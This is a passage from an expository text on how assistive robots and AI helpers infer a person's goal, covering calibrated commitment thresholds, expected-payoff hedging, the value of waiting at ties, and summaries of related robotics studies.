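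The designer calculates the map and the radius for a fixed environment. If the helper opens a door or moves a crate, the distances change and these calculations are out of date. Recalculating one radius takes fairly little compute, at nine calls to a path planner when there are five goals.

### When a stated 0.90 is really 0.60

If the helper's model is correct, a threshold of 0.90 means that at most one commitment in ten will be wrong. For example, suppose 1,000 people going to L and 1,000 going to R have all just walked three steps north. With β at ln 3, 450 of the first group and 50 of the second step west. The helper now believes with probability 0.90 that each of these 500 people is going to L, so it commits to L for all of them and is wrong about 50, or one in ten.

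The same reasoning applies to any rule that uses the observed moves to decide when to commit. The belief is already based on those moves, so stopping at a favourable moment doesn't bias it. Commitments made at probability p are wrong a fraction 1 − p of the time. If the probability has passed the threshold by the time of commitment, the error rate can only be lower than 1 minus the threshold.

With the forklift example's frequencies of 30 per cent for L and 20 per cent for R, the helper again commits to L 500 times at a stated probability of 0.90, but it is right only 60 per cent of the time. Each commitment therefore adds an average of 3.6 steps instead of saving the expected 0.6 after the delay.

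Raising the threshold is a poor solution. If every sideways step carries the same 3-to-2 odds but the helper assumes 9 to 1, the test that waits for a two-step margin picks the wrong goal 31 per cent of the time, although the designer set it up for an error rate of 5 per cent. The helper reports a probability of 0.99 when the margin reaches two steps, so it would still commit even with a threshold of 0.98.

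The number of commitments is the same in both cases, so a designer can't detect the fault by counting them. The remedy is *calibration*, which means checking the helper's probabilities against results and correcting them. The designer records the probability at each commitment and later finds out which goal the person wanted. If people wanted L in only 60 per cent of the cases where the helper reported 0.90, the helper should treat 0.90 as 0.60. Because 0.60 is below the break-even value of 0.86, it should not commit to L.

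Twenty commitments are enough to reveal a large calibration error. If a well-calibrated helper commits 20 times at a probability of 0.90, it should be right about 18 times, and being right only 12 times would be a clear warning. Distinguishing an accuracy of 0.90 from 0.85 takes about 150 commitments. A designer with few records may have to pool commitments from different places, which can hide a problem that occurs only near the forklift.

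The record should include the moments when the helper's probabilities cross the threshold. Probabilities that are accurate on average over a whole walk can still be too high at those moments, because the threshold selects the times when the helper is most confident. Part of the record should also come from jobs in which the helper only watches. If the helper brings crate L to someone who wanted R and the person makes do with L, the record will count the wrong prediction as correct.

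Calibration can't make weak evidence stronger. For example, a helper that always gives each of three equally common goals a probability of 1/3 is perfectly calibrated but never has a reason to commit to one.

### How early people commit

People may also decide without allowing for the quality of their evidence. *Inferring the goal of an approaching agent*, by Basili, Huber and colleagues, studied goal recognition by people instead of by an AI. A participant stood at one of three places in a kitchen while a person or a wheeled robot came through the door and went to one of those places. The participant pressed a button as soon as possible to show whether the agent was coming to the participant's place, and could change the answer later.

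Six men watched a person walk in, once with his face visible and once with sunglasses and a scarf hiding his gaze and head direction. Eight other participants watched the robot, which followed paths based on the person's.

| Approaching agent | Average distance at decision | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person, gaze visible | 3.9 m | 1.1% |
| Person, gaze hidden | 3.8 m | 6.5% |
| Robot | 3.9 m | 18.8% |

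The three places were only 4.6 to 5.2 metres from the agent's starting point, so participants typically decided after it had travelled about a metre. With the robot, they had weaker cues and made many more mistakes, but they didn't let it come closer before answering. Basili and colleagues point out that participants could have waited, and suggest they didn't realise how unreliable their judgements had become. Their timing resembles that of a helper that commits after a fixed number of moves, regardless of what those moves reveal.

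The participants did respond to the evidence to some extent. When they could see the person's gaze, the point at which they decided varied more, partly because they sometimes recognised the goal very early. They may also have been more willing to guess because they were told to answer as soon as possible, with no stated penalty for a mistake. The robot moved at about half the person's speed and differed from him in many other ways, and Basili and colleagues call the direct comparison ambiguous. The result is better evidence that people can commit too early than that robots' goals are inherently hard to recognise.

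### Requiring repeated agreement

Some systems commit to a goal when their guess stays the same over time, without calculating a probability that a designer could compare with the break-even point.

*CASPER: Cognitive Architecture for Social Perception and Engagement in Robots* (Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2024) describes a simulated kitchen robot that uses thresholds to decide which object a human is moving toward. The system is unrelated to the assistive robot of the same name that Liu and colleagues built. At each time step, it scores every object by how close the human is, whether the human is approaching it and how directly the human faces it, then scales the scores to sum to one. An object enters a list of the last four results only if its score exceeds 0.5, and it becomes the target only when it fills most of that list.

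In one run, the human was going to fetch a canned meal and briefly turned towards a water bottle. The bottle's score rose to the threshold and fell again, and the list kept the robot from treating it as the target. The delay from using the list hardly mattered, because the job lasted more than 90 time steps. On the running grid, where each move takes a step, requiring L to pass 0.57 on three of the last four moves would postpone the commitment to the sixth move and eliminate all the savings in steps.

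Liu and colleagues base the threshold on agreement between several answers instead of persistence over time. Their system, CASPER, asks a vision-language model the same question about the user's goal several times in parallel. It offers help only if the most common answer appears at least a set number of times. Otherwise it makes no offer and tries again while the user keeps steering. The user confirms or rejects an offer with a key press.

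The agreement rule prevented some premature guesses. In one example, the user was moving a toy and the gripper was still between a basket and a bag after 40 time steps, so the robot made no prediction. By 100 time steps the direction was clear, and the robot chose correctly. When Liu and colleagues removed the rule, a larger share of the predictions was wrong after both short and long stretches of steering. Accuracy improved with longer observation but levelled off after about 100 time steps, so they used that length in their trial with people.

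The share of answers that agree can differ from the probability that they are right, because all the answers come from one model given the same images and can share a mistake. If eight out of ten answers name crate L, L may be the goal much more or much less than 80 per cent of the time. A designer would have to record how often the most common answer is correct, as with a stated probability of 0.90.

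The key press makes a lower threshold reasonable, because a wrong guess no longer makes the robot do the wrong job. If a rejected offer were as bad for the human as one step on the grid, the break-even probability for making it would be 1/7, or 0.14. That may understate the annoyance of repeated interruptions, which Liu and colleagues designed the agreement rule to reduce. But waiting for agreement delayed the robot's response, and one participant complained that it was slow to recognise an attempt to push open a door.

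## Helping while several goals remain possible

A helper can often do something useful before it knows the human's goal. In the running example, suppose the human must carry either crate out through a passage beyond the grid, and a pallet is in the way. If the helper moves the pallet, the human saves 2 steps whether they are fetching crate L or crate R, and it makes no difference if they are going to the dock.

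To compare this with committing to one goal, the helper can calculate each action's *expected payoff*:

expected payoff = sum over every goal of (belief in the goal × steps the action saves under that goal)

If an action would make the job longer under some goal, the steps saved are negative.

| Action | Steps saved under L, R, D | Before the first move | After three steps north | After one step west |
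|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to L | 6, −8, −8 | −3.33 | −1.02 | 4.59 |
| Commit to R | −8, 6, −8 | −3.33 | −1.02 | −6.60 |
| Clear the passage | 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Do nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After three steps north, each crate has a probability of 0.498. Committing to L is then worth (0.498 × 6) − (0.502 × 8), or −1.02 steps, while clearing the passage is worth 0.997 × 2, or 1.99 steps.

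The table leaves out the one-step penalty for each move the helper waits before acting. The penalty is the same for committing and for clearing the passage, so it affects when to act but not which action is better. After three moves, it would turn the gain of 1.99 into a loss of 1.01. The helper should therefore clear the passage before the human moves, when doing so is worth 1.33, and keep watching afterwards.

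Having another useful action also raises the probability needed to commit. Without delay, committing to L is better than doing nothing once the probability of L passes the break-even point of 0.57. But if the helper has time for only one action, committing is better than clearing the passage only when that probability is above 0.71. A helper that compares expected payoffs makes this adjustment automatically. A designer using a fixed threshold would have to change it whenever the available actions changed.

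### Assuming the goal will soon be known

The table scores each action separately, but a helper acts many times, so an action's value also depends on what the helper can do next. Computing that value exactly requires planning for every belief the helper might later hold, a problem that Fern and colleagues proved PSPACE-complete.

As a shortcut, an AI teammate can calculate, for each possible goal, the value of taking an action now and then giving the best possible help to someone known to have that goal. It weights each value by the goal's current probability and adds up the results. This amounts to assuming that all doubt about the goal will disappear after the next action.

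Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) applied the same shortcut, called *hindsight optimization*, to robot arms in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. The robot plans as if it will know the person's goal when it chooses its later actions, so it can pick the best later actions for each goal separately. In practice, it has to choose actions that work reasonably well on average across the goals it can't yet tell apart, so its plan can underestimate the remaining work but never overestimate it.

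This optimism leads the helper to undervalue information. Suppose the helper first sees the human at (0,3), when the crates are equally likely and there has been no delay. It can wait for another move, or spend two steps reading a job sheet that names the crate. The shortcut assumes the helper will know the goal after one step of waiting, so it gives waiting a value of 5 steps, the full saving of 6 minus one step of delay. It gives reading the sheet a value of only 4, so the helper waits.

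But half the time, the next move will be north or south, which won't show which crate the human wants. Even a step west leaves a one-in-ten chance that the human wants R. Waiting is really worth about 2.7 steps, so the helper should read the sheet. After another step north, a helper using the shortcut makes the same comparison and waits again.

Javdani and colleagues accept this weakness because a person steering a robot constantly provides new evidence, so the robot doesn't have to seek it. They add that people get frustrated when a machine treats them mainly as a source of answers. The shortcut is also fast enough for their robot to choose a new motion 50 times a second.

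With more computing power, a helper can plan further ahead. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps someone build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing the design. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and a tree search uses these predictions to plan while the goal is still uncertain. This assistant was much more effective than one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

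### A guarantee when wrong help is harmless

Fern and colleagues also proved that a simple rule works well in a restricted kind of problem. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant prepares for one action the person might take, for example by opening a door. The person takes that action and saves some effort if it suits their goal, and otherwise ignores the offer and loses nothing.

The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done, weighted by their starting probabilities, and offers the action that suits the largest share of the remaining probability. Each refusal removes at least half of that probability. If the offered action suited at least half, the refusal rules out all of those goals. If it suited less than half, the action the person chose instead can't suit a larger share, so less than half remains.

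The true goal stays on the list, which limits the number of refusals. With 30 equally likely recipes, five refusals would leave at most 1/32 of the probability, but the true recipe alone has 1/30. The assistant can therefore make at most four wrong offers, however long the job is. For unequal starting probabilities, Fern and colleagues proved that the average number of wrong offers is at most the *entropy* of those probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the start. They also constructed a case in which any assistant's average number of wrong offers is at least half the limit for equally likely goals.

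The guarantee doesn't apply to the two crates and the dock, where one wrong commitment adds 8 steps. It also requires that the person never take an action unsuitable for their goal. One careless step would permanently remove the true goal from the list, just as a zero probability does under Bayes' rule.

Fern and colleagues tested expected-value assistants with 12 computer science students. In one task, the students walked through a grid with a door on every side of each cell, and the assistant opened one door before each move. The two versions of the assistant reduced the number of actions by 55 and 51 per cent from the minimum needed without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78 per cent.

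The other task was a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, where the students couldn't ignore what the assistant did. One version of the assistant assumed that it would give the best possible help from the next step onwards, and it reduced the number of actions the students took by 54 per cent. The other assumed that the student would finish alone after the assistant's next action, and it reduced the number by 64 per cent. The first version tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others, probably because its calculations assumed that the goal would be known by its next turn and that little would be lost by waiting.

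In tests with simulated people, planning several moves ahead raised the saving in the grid of doors from 54 to 62 per cent, but increased the time needed to choose an action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. It made almost no difference in the kitchen. The gain in the grid may be smaller with real people, because the simulated ones behaved exactly as the assistant's model predicted.

### Early help with real robots

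Experiments by Javdani and colleagues show how much useful work a robot can do before it knows the goal. They had 23 people use a joystick to position a robot's fork above one of three pieces of food. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards, which was necessary for every piece. The expected-cost robot therefore turned the fork immediately and moved towards all three.

They compared the expected-cost robot with one that gave no help until its confidence in one piece was high enough. On average, the robot that waited started helping after 29.4 seconds and helped for only 31 per cent of the time. With the expected-cost robot, people finished the whole movement in an average of 18.5 seconds, succeeded more often and ranked the robot higher. The robot that waited was not significantly faster than unaided control.

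The comparison may exaggerate the harm of waiting, because the waiting robot measured its confidence by how close the fork was to the nearest piece of food. It gave no help beyond a certain distance, even if the person's movements already suggested which piece they wanted. The robot might have started sooner if the threshold had applied to its belief about the person's goal.

People don't always welcome early help. In an easier task, ten people with robotics experience picked up objects faster and with less joystick movement when the robot helped from the start. But they felt less in control, and one complained of "feeling it has a mind of its own". They tended to prefer the robot that waited, although this preference was not statistically significant.

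In a third experiment, a person and a robot worked on the same row of four boxes. The person tied a ribbon around each box, and the robot had to stamp a different box from the one the person was working on. One version of the robot chose a box when its belief about the person's next box reached 50 per cent, and it never checked again. The expected-cost version kept updating its choice.

The version that committed to a goal finished in 60.6 seconds, compared with 65.9 for the version that kept updating. But 8 of the 26 people included in the analysis collided with the faster version, which the researchers defined as the robot's hand coming within 8 centimetres of theirs. Nobody collided with the version that kept updating. People who had a collision gave both versions lower ratings. The difference in speed doesn't show that committing saves time in general, because the two versions also used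 different software to plan the arm's motion.

### Training belief and assistance together

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a helper should give less help when the goal is less certain. Its system, BRACE, blends a person's control input with that of a trained expert program. A neural network sets each one's share of control based on the probabilities of all the goals and on nearby obstacles. When 12 people used BRACE to steer a cursor, the expert program's share averaged 0.28 at the start and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer.

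This seems to conflict with the feeding experiment because the two systems make different choices. BRACE decides how strongly to help, but it doesn't choose between actions that suit one goal and actions that suit several. Strong early help is safe if it turns a fork that needs turning anyway, but risky if it pulls a cursor towards one of several targets.

Most systems estimate the goal with a fixed model and then choose help based on the result. BRACE starts with a model fitted to 1,968 recorded cursor movements and keeps adjusting it while learning how to help. If a goal estimate leads to help at the wrong moment, training can change both the estimate and the response to it. The success rate was 81.5 per cent when the original goal model stayed fixed and 94.9 per cent when it trained together with the helping policy. The average completion time fell from 4.13 to 3.08 seconds.

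It isn't clear how much of that improvement comes from better beliefs. In another comparison, Farhadi and colleagues replaced the belief with equal probabilities for every goal, and the average time was 3.96 seconds. If the conditions were the same, the fixed goal model was no more useful than no information about the goal. That would be surprising, because the model was 91 per cent accurate halfway through a movement. The fixed version may have been a weak baseline.

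Training a belief to improve results can also stop it from being a true probability. A reported 0.90 might lead to well-timed help even if the person wants that goal in only 70 per cent of such cases. The mismatch may not matter inside BRACE, but a designer couldn't safely use the 0.90 in an expected-payoff calculation or compare it with a break-even threshold.

The theoretical argument for BRACE is less convincing than the trial. Farhadi and colleagues write in one place that its advantage shrinks as the goal becomes more uncertain, and in another that it is greatest when uncertainty is high. Their formula for the advantage over a helper that picks the most likely goal instead measures how much BRACE loses compared with a helper that knows the goal. In the trial, people succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time with BRACE, 92.5 per cent with its closest rival and 72.1 per cent without help. These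 are good results for the whole system, but they don't isolate the effect of training its parts together.

### Keys and doors

Shen and colleagues compared a helper that maximizes expected payoff with one that commits to a single goal. The first helper considers tasks such as picking up a key or opening a door. For each task and each possible goal, it calculates how many steps the human would save if the task were already done. It weights these savings by how probable it believes each goal is, then starts on the task with the highest total. Picking up a key saves the human no steps by itself, so the helper gives it the value of opening the matching door.

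In their running example, opening the blue door shortens the route to the red goal from 17 steps to 11, a saving of 6. If opening the door saves no steps for the green goal, its expected payoff is 3 steps when the two goals are equally likely and 4.8 when the red goal's probability reaches 0.8. The helper can therefore start towards the blue key while it is still unsure of the human's goal, as long as no other task has a higher expected payoff.

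This calculation leaves out how long the helper will take. A door 30 steps away counts as much as one 3 steps away, even if the human will get there first. *NOPA* (2023), a method for helpers in the home, subtracts a penalty for the helper's actions from the expected benefit. Shen and colleagues suggest adding such a penalty in future work.

The experiments tested five helpers in simulated buildings with 9 to 25 rooms and two to six possible goals. The paper reports 500 instances, although the published success rates match a total of 507. The helper could pass through walls, but the simulated human couldn't. The table gives the average number of steps saved.

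| Helper | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 14.42 | 9.89 | 17.01 | 15.88 | 11.57 | 13.71 |
| Commit at a threshold | 14.53 | 8.73 | 13.84 | 12.75 | 10.53 | 12.03 |
| Expected payoff without recognition | 13.29 | 6.34 | 12.06 | 11.06 | 8.20 | 10.14 |
| Commit after six moves | 11.44 | 6.84 | 13.78 | 9.81 | 8.08 | 9.93 |
| Nearest key and door | 1.86 | 2.22 | 5.21 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 4.13 |

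The helper without recognition treated every goal as equally likely throughout, but chose the task with the highest expected benefit. It achieved about three-quarters of the full method's savings. So in these buildings, choosing useful doors mattered more than knowing the goal. Committing to a goal after six moves was slightly worse than ignoring the human's moves.

When there were two goals, the threshold rule did slightly better than the expected-payoff rule, and it saved at least one step in 77 per cent of instances, compared with 70 per cent for expected payoff. An early guess between two goals is often right, and the helper can then concentrate on one route.

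With more goals, early guesses are more often wrong. Shen and colleagues give the example of a building where the green goal is behind a red door, and the red goal is further on, behind a green door. A human going to the red goal has to open the red door and pass close to the green goal. The threshold helper sees the human approaching the green goal, commits to that goal and never reconsiders, so it has no reason to fetch the green key that the human still needs.

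A helper that chooses actions by expected payoff can avoid this mistake without identifying the goal correctly. Opening the red door helps with both goals, so it is worth doing first. After that, opening the green door helps only if the human wants the red goal. If no remaining action would help with the green goal, opening the green door still has the highest expected payoff, even when the red goal's probability is only 0.2.

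The threshold helper was a weak baseline, however. Shen and colleagues based it on *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (Shvo and colleagues, 2022) but chose the threshold themselves. They set it only 0.05 above the probability each goal would have if all were equally likely, which gives 0.55 with two goals, 0.38 with three and 0.22 with six. A helper that commits at 0.22 could be wrong almost four times in five, even if its probabilities are accurate. In the running case, a threshold of 0.38 would make the helper commit after the first step north, when both crates have a probability of 0.46.

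The threshold helper also ignored what it had learned about the goal until it committed, and it could not switch goals afterwards. The results therefore show that choosing actions by expected payoff worked better than committing early and permanently, but not how it would compare with a higher threshold or with a helper that could abandon a wrong goal.

The simulated human was also unusually easy to predict, because it always planned the best route with the method the helper assumed and replanned as soon as a door opened. To test less predictable behaviour, Shen and colleagues made the human sometimes take a random action. The table gives the average number of steps the human needed, so lower is better.

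| Chance of a random action | Expected payoff | Commit at a threshold | Expected payoff without recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.84 | 42.52 | 44.41 |
| 0.1 | 47.29 | 51.34 | 49.65 |
| 0.2 | 50.55 | 59.62 | 51.75 |
| 0.3 | 57.69 | 69.32 | 60.09 |
| 0.4 | 65.35 | 64.11 | 69.11 |
| 0.5 | 76.18 | 87.07 | 78.26 |

Shen and colleagues write that choosing by expected payoff worked best at every noise level, but in their table the threshold rule did better at 0.4. That figure may be an error, because it is also better than the threshold rule's result at 0.3, when the human was less erratic.

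Much of the method's resistance to noise seems to come from how it chooses tasks. At a noise level of 0.2, recognising the goal saved only 1.2 more steps than treating all goals as equally likely. Random actions are also a poor substitute for regular detours, such as the one around the forklift.

### When no action suits every goal

Choosing actions that help several goals is a form of *hedging*. It works well when the goals share a difficult step, such as turning a fork or opening the same door. When they don't, an action that helps every goal may help each one only a little. Clearing the passage saves at most 2 steps, while correct help with a crate saves 6.

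In the keys-and-doors test, the helper without recognition relied entirely on hedging. It saved the human at least one step in 61 per cent of the instances with two goals, but in only 29 per cent of those with six. The full method also became less reliable with more goals, but it still saved steps in 55 per cent of the instances with six.

Sometimes there is no useful compromise. Javdani and colleagues describe a robot hand directly between two objects, where moving towards one means moving away from the other. From further back, the hand could have moved forward and got closer to both. The same would happen to a helper that had to walk from (0,0) to the correct crate on the grid in the running example. Its first six steps north would bring it closer to both L and R. At (0,6), a step west would bring it one step closer to L and one step further from R. If the crates were still equally likely,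 the expected gain from that step would be zero.

Hedging can still prevent serious mistakes. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared expected-cost assistance with a helper that picks a goal at random, weighted by the inferred probabilities, and then follows the best plan for it. In some puzzles, the quickest plan for the most likely goal made another goal impossible to reach. The expected-cost helper kept both likely goals reachable, while the random helper was less safe. But in a puzzle where the inferred probabilities were inaccurate, the expected-cost helper failed, and the random helper sometimes chose the right goal by luck.

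Choosing by expected payoff requires accurate probabilities just as much as using a threshold does. In the forklift example, after one step west, the helper assigns L a probability of 0.90 when the correct value is 0.60. It calculates that committing to L is worth 4.6 steps before any penalty for delay, compared with 2 for clearing the passage, so it commits. With the correct probability, committing is worth only 0.4, so clearing the passage would have been better.

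Early errors can also build up. In the cooking tests by Ghose and colleagues, one helper acted on unreliable early estimates of the recipe, and its mistakes made the real recipe harder to recognise. Their own method often began with actions common to most recipes, partly so that the person's next action would reveal more about the goal.

Comparing averages also ignores risk. When L has a probability of 0.71, committing to it and clearing the passage both save about 2 steps on average, but committing makes the job 8 steps longer in 29 per cent of cases, while clearing the passage never makes it longer. If wrong help also damages the person's trust, the designer should count it as a loss of more than 8 steps. Counting it as 12 would raise the probability of L at which committing becomes better than clearing the passage from 0.71 to 0.78.

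## Waiting when the leading goals are tied

After three steps north, crates L and R each have a 0.498 probability of being the human's goal. If no remaining action would help with both goals, the helper can guess, keep watching or leave the job to the human.

### Where ties come from

Many ties come from the floor plan. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, describe an airport hall with one entrance and two boarding gates, one to the left and one to the right. A traveller can walk four steps straight ahead before turning, and nobody can tell which gate they want until they turn. The paper calls a path *non-distinctive* if it is the beginning of a shortest route to at least two goals. The length of the longest such path is the layout's *worst-case distinctiveness*, which is 4 for the airport. For the two crates it is 6, because a human can walk from (0,0) to (0,6) and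 still be on a shortest route to either. Waiting six steps would cancel the entire saving from correct help.

These figures assume that people take shortest routes. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019), the airport's figure rises from 4 to 6 when travellers may exceed the shortest route by up to two steps. Gaps in sensor coverage also cause ties. If a traveller turns towards one gate and no sensor detects the turn, the goal stays hidden even though the movement fits only that gate.

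*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) separates the same two causes mathematically. People with different goals may behave identically, or they may behave differently in ways the observer can't distinguish. A designer needs to know which cause applies. A better camera will break the tie sooner if the helper's sensor measures only how far north the human is, but not if the human always walks straight to (0,6) before turning.

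By their analysis, an observer also can't learn more about the goal than the variety of behaviour allows. Telling apart thirty equally likely recipes takes 4.9 bits, but if cooks begin them in only four distinguishable ways, watching the beginning yields at most 2 bits.

More observation of the same kind therefore doesn't help. The odds between the crates stay even however many steps north the helper watches.

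### Observers that break ties too early

Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, studied ties in recordings of real traffic. Cars on a roundabout follow the same arc whichever exit they are heading for, and pedestrians at a junction often share a stretch of ground before they separate. A neural network trained to name the goal gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92 at 48.4 per cent of the moments tested for cars and 51.2 per cent for pedestrians. Training rewarded the network for putting all the probability on the correct goal, even when the path so far fitted several.

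Another kind of observer runs a separate motion filter for each goal. Anschel and Keren explain that when two goals are equally likely, this observer can commit to whichever fits the early, noisy measurements slightly better. Their method generates complete paths to every candidate goal, fits them to the movements seen so far and compares the fits using Bayes' rule. It was confidently wrong at 14.1 per cent of moments for cars and 17.0 per cent for pedestrians.

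That is a large improvement, but the probabilities were still too high. If they were accurate, a goal given a probability of 0.92 or more would be wrong at most 8 per cent of the time, so confident mistakes couldn't exceed 8 per cent of all moments.

Committing early does less harm when the routes to different goals separate quickly. In a simulation with three such goals, the neural network ranked the true goal first 88.4 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for the new method. However, the neural network was still confidently wrong about five times as often as the new method.

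### What one more step is worth

Suppose the helper first sees the human at (0,3), with the probabilities from the running case and no delay so far. If it waits for one more move, it may see any of the following:

| Next move | Chance of it | Leading goal's probability | Best choice | Expected payoff before delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.25 | 0.90 (L) | Commit to L | 4.59 |
| East | 0.25 | 0.90 (R) | Commit to R | 4.59 |
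| North | 0.45 | 0.50 (a tie) | Don't help | 0 |
| South | 0.05 | 0.48 (a tie) | Don't help | 0 |

A sideways move has a probability of 0.50, so the average payoff is 2.29. Subtracting one step for the delay makes waiting worth 1.29. Guessing now is worth −1.02 and never helping is worth 0, so the helper should wait.

The figure of 1.29 understates the value of waiting, because it includes the penalty for delay even when the helper ends up doing nothing. In the running case, a helper that never acts scores zero however long it has watched, so waiting is worth 1.79. If the helper can also keep waiting after another step north, waiting is worth about 2.7.

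Different costs can reverse the decision. The next table subtracts the delay in every case, as before.

| Steps added by a wrong guess | Steps lost per move of delay | Guess now | Wait for one move | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | −1.02 | 1.29 | Wait |
| 8 | 2 | −1.02 | 0.29 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 1.99 | 2.58 | Wait |
| 2 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.58 | Guess |

When a wrong guess adds only 2 steps, guessing is better than doing nothing, even at a tie. A helper that waits and sees another step north can therefore still guess, and the table includes that option. In this example, guessing immediately is better than waiting only if the penalty for a wrong guess is low and the penalty for delay is high.

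The general rule is to wait if

expected payoff of the best action after the next move − expected payoff of the best action now > cost of the delay

With the original costs, the left side is 2.29 − 0, which is more than 1. In the last row of the table, it is 3.58 − 1.99 = 1.59, which is less than 2. If the next move can't change which action is best, the left side is zero, and waiting for that move only wastes time.

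*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software that offers help without being asked, uses a similar comparison. It treats silence as an action whose value includes the chance to observe more before intervening. Under this framework, the software should intervene only when intervening is worth more than staying silent. The framework is a guide for designing such systems, so it doesn't establish that real ones estimate the value of silence well.

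The estimate can easily be wrong. Waiting at (0,3) beats doing nothing only if the chance of a sideways move is above about 0.22. The noisy-rational model gives 0.50, because it assumes someone going to L is equally happy to walk north or west. If people prefer to walk straight until they have to turn, the wait is nearly worthless. And if a sideways step justifies a probability of only 0.60, as in the forklift example, committing after it is worth 0.4, and a helper that waits for it loses 0.8 steps on average instead of gaining 1.29.

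Looking only one move ahead can also make a helper stop waiting too soon. Suppose the human is in a corridor, two steps from the exit, and the turn they take there will reveal the goal with certainty. Neither of the first two moves is worth waiting for by itself, but waiting for all three gives a net gain of 6 − 3 = 3 steps.

### Choosing a side

If guessing is the best option, or a deadline forces a choice, the helper needs a rule for picking one of the tied goals, such as a fixed order, a random choice or the prior. Suppose 200 people reach a tie, and 100 go to each crate. A helper that always picks L saves the people who want L 600 steps in total and adds 800 for the people who want R. A helper that picks at random adds 100 steps to each group's total on average. Both rules add 200 steps overall, but with the fixed order only the people who want R have extra steps.

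A programmer may introduce this bias without noticing, because many functions that find the largest value in a list return the first one when several are tied. Rounding can also break the tie by making one of two equal probabilities larger in the sixteenth decimal place. An advantage of a deliberate fixed order over a random choice is that the human can learn the order and plan around it.

Records of earlier jobs can improve the guess. If 120 of the 200 people want L, always picking L saves them 720 steps in total but adds 640 for the other 80, who get the wrong help every time. The net saving is 80 steps. A helper whose prior already includes these records must not use them again to break a tie. A tie then means that the person's moves favour R by just enough to cancel L's initial advantage, so picking L because it is more common would count the records twice.

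### Changing sides

A helper that chooses a side again after every move can do worse than one that guesses once. Suppose it stands midway between the crates, three cells from each, and sensor noise makes the probability of L alternate between 0.51 and 0.49 with each move. If the helper always walks towards the more probable crate, it steps west, then east, and after six moves it is back where it started. The general-purpose models in the *MindZero* grid world failed in a similar way. Breaking ties at random produces the same behaviour if the helper draws again at every step, so it should draw once and keep the result.

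One remedy is for the helper to start only when one crate leads by a set margin, and to switch only when the other crate leads by the same margin. With a margin of 0.30, the helper starts towards L when the human steps west and the probability of L reaches 0.90. If the human then steps back east, the crates are tied again and the helper keeps going towards L. A second step east raises the probability of R to 0.90, and the helper switches.

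Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the expected payoff of any change of plan. For the two crates, the expected payoff of committing to R exceeds that of committing to L by 14 times R's lead in probability. With a penalty of 4 steps, the helper switches from L to R only if R leads by more than 4/14, or about 0.29. This is nearly the same as requiring a lead of 0.30, but the designer can base the penalty on the distance the helper would have to walk back.

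Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used a similar rule for an AI teammate in a game about catching moving targets. The AI changed its plan only if the new plan was expected to score at least 20 per cent more points. In pilot tests, people found the AI erratic with a lower threshold and rigid with a higher one. A percentage works in that game because every target is worth points. It would not work for the two crates, because the current plan's expected payoff can be zero or less, and 20 per cent more than zero is still zero.

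### When waiting fails

A helper can wait so long that helping is no longer worthwhile. A helper that has watched the running case from the start has already lost three steps when the human reaches (0,3). The human then has a 0.50 chance of moving sideways, which would make committing worth only 0.59 steps, so waiting is worth about 0.3 steps. If the human takes a fourth step north instead, the helper should give up, because after one more move committing would need a probability of 0.93 to break even, and a first sideways step would raise it only to 0.90.

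*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) compared waiting with early guessing in an online game. A person and a simulated robot had to visit five or six places between them as quickly as possible. One version of the robot replanned only when the person reached a place. Another guessed the person's destination from their motion and kept replanning on the way. Across 196 participants, the guessing robot was wrong 27 per cent of the time, but teams still finished 0.47 seconds sooner with it than with the waiting robot. People also rated it 0.91 points higher on a seven-point scale. A robot that knew each destination immediately saved 0.69 seconds, so the imperfect guesses gave about two-thirds of the possible time saving.

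Mistakes did little harm in that game because the robot could turn round at any moment. The 27 per cent error rate also reflects the experiment's design. Participants clicked on a destination and their character followed a preset curve that began off to one side, so the rate may not apply to people who walk for themselves.

The human may also be waiting for the helper. Someone at (0,3) who has noticed that the helper fetches crates may stop to see which one it brings, while the helper stands still until the human moves. A similar deadlock was possible in Liu and colleagues' game, where some places needed both partners at once and whoever arrived first had to stay until the other came. If the two went to different places of this kind, each would wait for the other. The least adaptive robot in the study had a rule to leave its place and go to the person when this happened. Such a rule works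 only if one partner has it, because if both leave to join the other, they can swap places.

Some ties last until the end of the job. Two tools may hang on the same hook, so every step towards one is also a step towards the other. Or the human may not have chosen a goal yet, so watching can't reveal it. Unless the helper can break the tie by steering the human or asking, it needs a time limit on waiting.

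### Buridan's ass and the deadline

A puzzle named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan seems to cast doubt on whether a deadline can work. An ass stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012) argues that this could really happen, though very rarely.

Lamport's argument assumes continuity, meaning that a tiny change in where the ass starts makes only a tiny change in where it is later. An ass that starts at either bale stays there. So for any time limit, as the starting point moves smoothly from the left bale to the right one, the ass's position at the time limit must also move smoothly from left to right. Some starting points must therefore leave the ass between the bales when time runs out. Lamport concludes that no physical process can be guaranteed to turn a continuous input into a choice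 between separate options within a fixed time.

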